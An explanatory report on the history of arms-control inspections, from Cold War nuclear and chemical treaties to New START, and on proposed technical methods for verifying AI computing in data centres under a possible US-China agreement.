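The longest early argument was over nuclear tests. American officials wanted inspectors to visit places where instruments had recorded tremors that might be earthquakes or secret underground explosions. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 inspections, and the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviet side hinted again at two or three.

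On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would allow no inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Three weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where outsiders could detect them from a distance. It did not ban underground tests. The arms treaties of the 1970s also relied on satellites instead of inspectors.

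Soviet policy changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests that July and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set out to test whether he meant it. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, describes the agreement he negotiated for the group in May 1986. Under it, American and Soviet scientists would put seismometers near each country's main test site without waiting for a treaty. By the end of August they had three stations running about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site in Kazakhstan.

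Both governments limited the project. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, military officials flew to each station before every test to switch off and seal the instruments. Restarting them took so long that the stations were down about half the time. Cochran thought the shutdowns did little harm, because the aim was to show that such stations could detect unannounced tests, and the shutdowns gave the Americans advance notice of tests, which the Soviet Union had never given before.

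The Reagan administration, which opposed a test ban, let Soviet seismologists visit the planned stations in Nevada only if they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of a measuring device that the administration favoured. Otherwise, their visas limited them to seven days and barred them from the stations. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. He was an interested party, but the visa rules support his claim as far as this project is concerned.

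The Soviet Union first accepted inspection in a formal agreement in September 1986, when 35 states meeting in Stockholm adopted rules to reduce the fear of a surprise attack in Europe. Under the U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, a state had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. It had to invite observers to exercises above 17,000 troops and could not refuse an inspection. The rules applied as far east as the Ural Mountains, whereas a 1975 agreement had covered only a 250-kilometre strip of Soviet territory. They did not limit anyone's forces, so inspectors checked only what states had announced about their exercises.

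States rarely used the new right to inspect, though the principle mattered more than the number of inspections. Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, counts five inspections in 1987, one of them by the United States. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the Soviet concession on inspection to Gorbachev, his inexperienced foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator at the talks, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 was not decisive. Opposition was not limited to Moscow; the Swedish diplomat Lars-Erik Lundin writes that the military establishments of several countries strongly opposed inspection.

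### Counting missiles under the INF Treaty

Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

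The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with photographs and diagrams. The lists included 130 places that inspectors could visit on the Soviet side, some of them in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side, including bases in five West European countries. Inspectors then checked the lists in five ways.

| Inspection | Timing | Task |
|---|---|---|
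| Baseline | Within 60 days from 1 July 1988 | Count the missiles and equipment at each site |
| Elimination | Until mid-1991 | Watch the other side burn, blow up, crush or cut up its missiles |
| Close-out | When a site left the programme | Confirm that nothing banned remained |
| Short-notice | Up to 20 a year at first, falling to 10 | Return to former sites to check that no missiles had come back |
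| Factory gate | Day and night for up to 13 years | Check what left one plant in each country |

The inspections took a lot of people. Harahan reports early estimates that the American side alone would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. The United States and the Soviet Union could conduct more than 340 inspections in the first full year. The encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that they carried out more than 230 in the first year.

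Factory-gate inspections helped distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones, which satellites could not do. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. In October 1987, Soviet negotiators said that the first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). The United States therefore gained the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gates. In return, Soviet inspectors moved to Magna, Utah, to watch a plant that had made parts of the American Pershing II missile.

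INF Treaty inspectors examined vehicles long enough to hold a banned missile and opened a small sample of the sealed canisters, but they never saw the production lines. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), chief American negotiator Maynard Glitman recalled half-jokingly suggesting that they X-ray the rest. A scientist replied that a strong enough machine would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty anyway, and engineers later built one that worked. The Soviet Union also had to open the roofs of its SS-25 garages up to six times a year and roll the missiles out for American satellites to photograph.

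None of this could prove that the Soviet Union had no secret store of missiles, as the CIA's deputy director admitted to senators in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. But the treaty also banned test flights, and a country can't rely for long on missiles it never tests. Glitman said the negotiators chose 13 years because experts thought any hidden missiles would be obsolete by then.

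Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States, relying on its own intelligence, accused Russia of testing a new missile in the banned range. Russia denied the charge. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

### What Washington did when Moscow agreed

American negotiators had originally asked for much more. In March 1987 they proposed the right to inspect any site where they suspected banned missiles, a demand known as "anywhere, anytime". Refusing an inspection would itself break the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S* (1987) reported that the plan would also send some 200 Soviet inspectors to between 6 and 14 American facilities. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, argued that the United States would gain more than it lost, because it was the more open society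 and had more to learn from inspections.

Some hard-liners had hoped that the demand would make the Soviet Union reject a treaty, according to Time. Instead, in April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz checks that went beyond what the United States was prepared to accept. The FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies then resisted the American proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem", after the breakfast cereal, because the American draft would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to a Kellogg's factory to check whether anyone was building missiles there.

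In late August the United States dropped its demand for resident inspectors, which it later revived for Votkinsk, and asked for surprise visits to far fewer places. Officials denied that this was a retreat, saying that Gorbachev had just accepted a complete ban, which was easier to police than a limit of 100 warheads on each side. But Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*, also warned that the Soviets might use inspections to acquire American technology unrelated to the treaty.

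The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own account, secret at the time, gives both reasons. The complete ban prompted a review that weighed the value of searching suspected Soviet sites against the drawbacks of letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive facilities and private property. The review concluded that the United States was better off without "anywhere, anytime" inspections. The final treaty let inspectors visit only places already connected with the missiles.

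Glitman suspected that the Soviets were bluffing to score propaganda points when they offered to open more than the Americans would. Documents at the National Security Archive suggest that at least some of the offers were serious. In talks on long-range weapons during the December summit, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev proposed letting inspectors count the bombs on each bomber. The American negotiator Paul Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that." Washington did not take up these offers, so nobody found out how far the Soviets would have gone.

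Perle was probably right that the open side learns more from inspections, but it can still lose a great deal from them. Soviet officials could already read about American industry in newspapers, so visits were most useful to them for learning what companies and the Pentagon still kept secret. The American government would face the same problem if it demanded the right to enter any Chinese data centre, because Chinese inspectors could then demand to enter the buildings where OpenAI and Anthropic keep their model weights.

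### The secret Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development and production of germ weapons. It created no inspectorate. A member that suspected another of violating it could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly enlarged its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected a weapons accident could not prove it.

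Defectors supplied the missing evidence. CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes the two most important. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992. Pasechnik left almost two years after the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, so the Soviet government was still hiding a forbidden biological weapons programme while it let American inspectors live beside the Votkinsk missile plant.

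British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in 1991. Soviet officials, including Alibek, visited American ones that December, and Alibek later wrote that he saw no sign of the weapons programme his superiors had told him to expect. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme had existed, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a Trilateral Agreement to visit one another's sites. Teams visited several civilian facilities in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories, and the visits stopped.

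According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part in the agreement, considered it a significant achievement because it produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991. But he also said that it had "failed dramatically" because Russia would not fully account for what it had done. The article adds that verification is technically difficult because laboratories need dangerous germs to develop vaccines, and because a violator can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive. Secret AI models raise a similar problem, since an operator can delete the weights in minutes.

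In the late 1990s members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol that provided for declarations of relevant laboratories, random visits and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. The government said the work was defensive, but foreign inspectors would have questioned it.

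The American criticism of the draft was partly justified, because its visits could easily have missed a well-hidden programme. But rejecting the draft left members with little besides voluntary exchanges of information on topics such as biodefence research and unusual outbreaks of disease. The members set up a working group to strengthen the convention in 2022. Dando and Whitby (2025) call the two decades before that wasted and doubt that change will come soon. When it does, they expect the convention to need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

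### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspectorate that the BWC lacks. It also lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's executive council, within 12 hours, can stop the inspection. To protect secrets, the host can cover equipment, lock away papers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random.

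No government has ever made such a request. One reason is that an accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and another is that the search may fail. The host can get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country, but it can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, so it may have five days to clean up. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim innocence, and the accuser looks foolish or malicious.

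In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, American officials said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, and Chinese officials have remembered the incident as an example of American bullying.

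An accused country can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of its accuser. The 1998 American act that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse such an inspection, or any other, if it might threaten national security, although the convention allows no such refusal. If the United States used this power, it would have trouble objecting when another country refused an inspection.

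In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write that countries hesitate to accuse a suspect that has a powerful protector. Their essay came out of a two-day event in April 2026 that used treaty data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They propose an AI inspectorate with a global network that would monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and data that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no country would have to accuse another.

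Automatic triggers would make a search that finds nothing less embarrassing, because no government would have made an accusation. They would also produce false alarms. Suppose the network watches 1,000 data centres and each innocent one has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm each month. Inspectors would visit about ten innocent sites a month. If one site is cheating and the network has an 80% chance of detecting it that month, only about 7% of the alarms would be real. A higher threshold would spare innocent companies but miss more violations, and governments would have to agree on the threshold in advance. A host country could still refuse to let inspectors in, and an ally could still shield it from the consequences.

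The proposed treaty would have many members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that in bilateral treaties the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. A pact between the United States and China alone would therefore probably rely on each side's own inspectors, as the INF treaty did, more than on the new body they describe. They also warn that governments would struggle to hire inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

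### The end of New START

INF was a model for larger treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. The first, START I, took effect in 1994. New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, which stayed under covers so that the host could prove their number without revealing their design.

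The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the United States tried to restart them in 2022 and Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped carrying out its verification measures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". American officials could have been more certain about this if inspections had continued.

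In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on one, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking as a somewhat encouraging sign.

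Wolf (2026) reported within a week that Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. Each country now has to check such promises from outside the other's territory, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are on a missile in its silo.

### China's record with inspectors

China has admitted many international inspectors to its factories but none to its nuclear forces. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, declared former weapons facilities and has received hundreds of inspections, mostly at ordinary chemical plants. Inspectors also check the destruction of chemical shells that the Japanese army left in China in 1945, which is clearly in China's interest. Chinese regulators work with the International Atomic Energy Agency on civil nuclear power. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes nuclear regulation as a success by most accounts,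 even though the Chinese regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party.

China has been more guarded about nuclear testing. It refused to join the 1963 test ban and exploded its first bomb the next year. It tested for the last time in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September. During the negotiations, it opposed letting countries use their own intelligence to justify inspections and helped set a high threshold for approving one, at 30 votes in a council of 51. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that it is not on course to take effect, so no country can request an inspection. When the US State Department raised concerns in 2020 about activity at China's Lop Nur test site, China denied wrongdoing and the matter stayed unresolved.

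In 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, exchange data and let one another's officers inspect their troops. The agreement covers only conventional forces in this border area, not China's most sensitive weapons, but it shows that China does not object in principle to reciprocal military inspection.

China has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A small force also depends more on secrecy, since an enemy that knew where every missile was might hope to destroy them all. China could object to inspections of its AI computing on similar grounds as long as it has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. For biological weapons, however, China has long called for a verification protocol and the United States has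 opposed one. China risks little by calling for a protocol while American opposition makes one unlikely.

Researchers from the United States and China have begun to look for a shared starting point for verification. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation to examine what the two governments could check. It concluded that finding arrangements both would accept needs more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

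### Which conditions mattered

The change of Soviet leader best explains why inspection began when it did. The United States had been proposing inspections for more than 30 years, and the Soviet Union accepted them 18 months after Gorbachev took power. The timing is harder to explain by technology, because missiles could be counted by satellite from the 1960s. New START's collapse also points to politics, because warheads were no harder to count in 2023 than in 2011.

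Outsiders can easily misjudge such a change. In November 1987 Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to cuts that protected Soviet advantages. Two weeks later Gorbachev signed a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He also had military reasons to sign, since American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

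But even under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union kept some programmes secret. Missile bases were large, and American satellites had already located many of them, so a false declaration would have been risky. Biopreparat's laboratories looked like civilian ones, and outsiders had little to check a declaration against until Pasechnik defected. The contrast suggests that even a reforming government is more willing to declare what its rival can already partly see. A few cases cannot prove this, especially since what could be counted could usually also be observed from outside. Large AI data centres can be counted and observed from outside, but the models inside them cannot.

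Reciprocity made inspection acceptable to the Soviet Union, but the Trilateral Agreement failed even though all three countries had opened sites under it. Reciprocity had its clearest effect on the United States, which had demanded certain inspections for years but dropped the demand when it had to accept the same inspections at home.

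## Checking AI computation without exposing secrets

Fear of reciprocal inspections could also block an AI agreement, unless a country can show what its data centres are doing without revealing its models and data to a rival. Lawfare describes computing methods that could help. One country runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. These methods apply to declared data centres, so countries would also have to search for hidden ones.

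### One scheme, step by step

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme of this kind, and later designs share much of its structure. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and China wants to show that one of its data centres has kept to the limit.

1. China declares the chips in the building. Inspectors from both countries count them, check how they connect to each other and to the outside, and install monitors so that nobody can change this later.
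2. Equipment in the building records what the chips do. During training, a record might contain the model's weights at one moment, the next batch of data, and the weights afterwards. The equipment turns each record into a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the record. The United States receives the hash and China keeps the record. American officials cannot work out the record from its hash, but China can no longer change the record unnoticed.
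3. American officials pick some of the hashes at random.
4. China sends the matching records, encrypted, to a data centre that both countries have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there confirm that each record matches its hash, then repeat the work. If the starting weights and the data produce the final weights that China claimed, the record is true. The computers also test whether the work broke the agreement.
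5. Only a pass or fail leaves the trusted data centre, which then erases the records.
6. American officials add up the chip-hours in the records and subtract them from what the declared chips could have done. If few hours are missing, the site had no room for a large secret training run.

Scher and Thiergart call the last step "compute accounting". It matters because reruns can only test work that left a record.

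Harack and colleagues propose putting the trusted data centre in a neutral country, where both sides would guard it and perhaps each have the right to wipe its memory in an emergency. They think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of its security problems. A working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes instead that three small clusters of checking computers go inside the inspected country's data centre. Each government would trust one cluster and a third party would trust the other. The records would never leave the building, but every monitored building would need its own set of clusters, and each set is another place from which secrets could leak.

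### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This chance is nearly the same whether the data centre has produced a million records or a billion, so sampling takes little work even when there are many records. Smaller violations require more checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would give a 96% chance of detection if 0.1% of records were false.

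Whether 1% is small enough depends on the size of the site. The Horinger data centre, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year at 40% of the H100's top 8-bit speed. One percent of that is 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the limit in this example. If every record covered the same amount of computing, 300 checks a year would probably expose a violation well before it reached the limit.

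The calculation assumes that the verifier chooses records at random, and only after receiving the hashes. It also assumes that a rerun detects every false record. If reruns detected only half of them, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of success, and the verifier would need about 600 to get back to 95%.

Honest records can also fail to match a rerun. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. According to the working draft, an exact rerun requires knowing the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The draft reports an exact replay of a small language model's output, using software that imitates the original chip, but that software was not designed for speed.

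If 0.1% of honest records failed to match, an honest data centre would have a 26% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks. An operator that cheated could then dismiss a real violation as a malfunction. But if the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, including how much more the operator must reveal at each stage.

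### Counting chips and checking where they are

The first step of the scheme is the closest to existing practice. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess ten methods that the US government could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Six of these methods check where chips are. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same ten methods could help monitor an international agreement.

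| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, during setup |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate |
| Demanding the return of randomly chosen chips | New | High | Moderate |
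| Measuring signal delay | New | High | Low |

The other four check who is buying or renting the chips and whether the stated purpose fits the customer's business. None of the ten shows which model a chip is training.

Even on-site inspectors can miss diverted chips. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment actually works. For video inspections, where an operator could use AI to fake the footage, they suggest asking staff to do unpredictable things, such as open a particular rack.

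Under a random-return system, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip that has been moved to another country. Removing a chip need not disrupt the data centre much, since operators already replace faulty ones. A pact between the United States and China would need a different destination, because neither country would want to hand working chips to the other's diplomats.

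Signal delay can be used to check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through ordinary optical fibre. If the reply returns after 1 millisecond, the round trip was at most about 200 kilometres, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the landmark. Any time spent signing the message means the chip is even closer. Several landmarks can narrow the area further.

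The 100-kilometre limit assumes ordinary fibre. A radio link carries signals at nearly the full speed of light, so the limit rises to about 150 kilometres. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes, so a reply from a chip that really is nearby may take several milliseconds. If the verifier therefore allows 5 milliseconds, a smuggler with a direct private fibre could answer from 500 kilometres away. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could put the key in a computer beside the landmark and move the chip anywhere.

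Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Checking Chinese-made chips is harder because American officials would have to trust keys installed by Huawei or another Chinese company.

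### What experiments have shown

A verifier also needs evidence that the declared chips have done no unrecorded work. Electric current can provide some, because chips draw it in a different pattern during training than during inference (answering users' requests). In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Gargiulo also tested four ways of disguising training, and an improved detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of them.

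The detector in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, learned the patterns of the declared work rather than those of training, and flagged everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU running a small model, including training hidden by five strategies. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds.

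The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is good for one chip, but separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large data centre would have to combine readings or wait for stronger evidence before calling an inspector.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. The verifier has to record the declared work first to set the detector's alarm level, and an operator can secretly train a model during that recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. The detector still caught undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it that way would have thought it was working. The experiment did not include an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the detector, as a government might.

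Chips also report their own temperature, power and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell below 90% for 5 of 20 kinds of workload, and Kimpson notes that it dropped to 43% for one disguise designed with knowledge of the detector. The readings come through software on the operator's machines, so a verifier would need assurance that nobody had altered them.

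Other prototypes test the reruns. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, into blocks and hashes the data passing between them. It then reruns a sample of the blocks using confidential computing, a feature of some current chips that encrypts data so the machine's owner can't read it and signs a statement of which code ran. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that the recording adds 11–36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it also takes 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, or roughly 90 to 150 terabytes for a million. Doing all the training inside the protected hardware was impractical even for small models, so this approach also needs sampling.

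Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a trusted data centre, because they let an operator prove that a computation produced a given result while keeping its private inputs secret. They are still slow. The working draft cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, which the chip could process in about a second without a proof. Even so, 300 such proofs would take only about 67 chip-hours. The bigger obstacle is that these proofs work with whole numbers, so the problem of reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding inside one is still unsolved.

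All these results come from small systems, and most come from researchers testing their own defences. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger trials that have begun. The first is the company's own pilot, which intercepts network traffic on a rack of H200 chips and recomputes the work. The second is a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Neither trial had reported results when Amodo described them in the summer of 2026.

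### Designs that nobody has built

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would also alter parts of the traffic where an operator could hide a message, such as unused fields and the exact timing of each packet. The chips could still run a forbidden job, but the operator could not send the result out through the gateway without leaving a record for the verifier to challenge. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

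Their design assumes that guards and sensors can rule out any other route for data, including someone carrying out a drive. It also assumes that most of the traffic is answers to customers. Training is harder to monitor because chips exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found no published design for hashing that internal traffic as it passes along the wires.

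A simpler approach is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. The limit would become less useful if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

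Engineers could also build monitoring into the chip. A meter could count its operations, or a separate guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case could check its instructions. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, including meters and proofs of training, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and that it would take another 4 years before enough of the world's chips had them. Scher and Thiergart think one version of the guarantee processor could be ready in under two years and attached to existing chips. But *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such devices reveal nothing about data centres that don't have them, where a race could continue in secret.

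### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, suggest combining six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Logs that the chip produces | Each side may distrust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Unsolved technical and security problems |
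| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, plus reruns | Probably needs trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff whom inspectors question | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted data | Other countries cannot easily check it |

A complete version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a country trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but network taps and sensors would both rely on trusted computers to analyse their data, so a flaw in those computers could weaken both. Baker and colleagues also expect a determined country could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people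 could start much sooner.

Harack and colleagues chose deliberately difficult assumptions when they judged which agreements countries could verify. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail.

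| Agreement | If it began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
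| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is a forecast and depends on governments paying for the work. Harack and colleagues think some external devices might need only several months of focused effort, but they leave open whether anyone can secure the trusted data centre their scheme depends on. Scher and Thiergart note that countries can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. For example, inspectors could live at a data centre, although they would see more of its secrets.

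In a November 2026 paper on US–Chinese cooperation on verification, Shih and colleagues divide the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. Inspections and interviews fit under oversight, reruns and cryptographic proofs under proof, and taps, sensors and chip functions under infrastructure. Before choosing among them, governments would have to turn broad goals like "this country develops AI responsibly" into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this site did no training in May."

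### Who builds the equipment

A network tap sits close to a company's most valuable models. China would suspect American engineers of spying if they built the taps in its data centres, while the United States would doubt the readings if Chinese engineers built them. Opening up a chip would not settle whether it had been tampered with. The working draft cites researchers who hid a malicious function by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, leaving the circuit's layout intact. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

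The draft therefore has each country rely on its own equipment. An optical splitter, which is little more than fused strands of glass, sends the same signal to both countries' equipment. Suppose an American device in a Chinese data centre sends out hashes. China receives a copy of the signal, calculates the hashes itself and confirms that nothing else has left the building. It can also pass the signal through its own relay to remove any message hidden in the timing, while the United States checks that the relay has not changed the hashes. A device could still leak one bit by making a deliberate error, so the countries would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate.

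Harack and colleagues propose keeping the equipment simple enough for the two countries to build together on older chip production lines. Both countries could then test it and destroy a few randomly chosen devices to look inside.

The fear that a rival could switch chips off is harder to remove, because some proposals deliberately include that power. Under a licensing system, a chip would stop working unless it received regular permission. The United States could shut down Chinese data centres in a crisis if it controlled the licences, but if China controlled its own, it could leave the agreement and keep using its chips. The countries could split the licensing key so that several parties had to approve each licence, but then any one of them might be able to block it.

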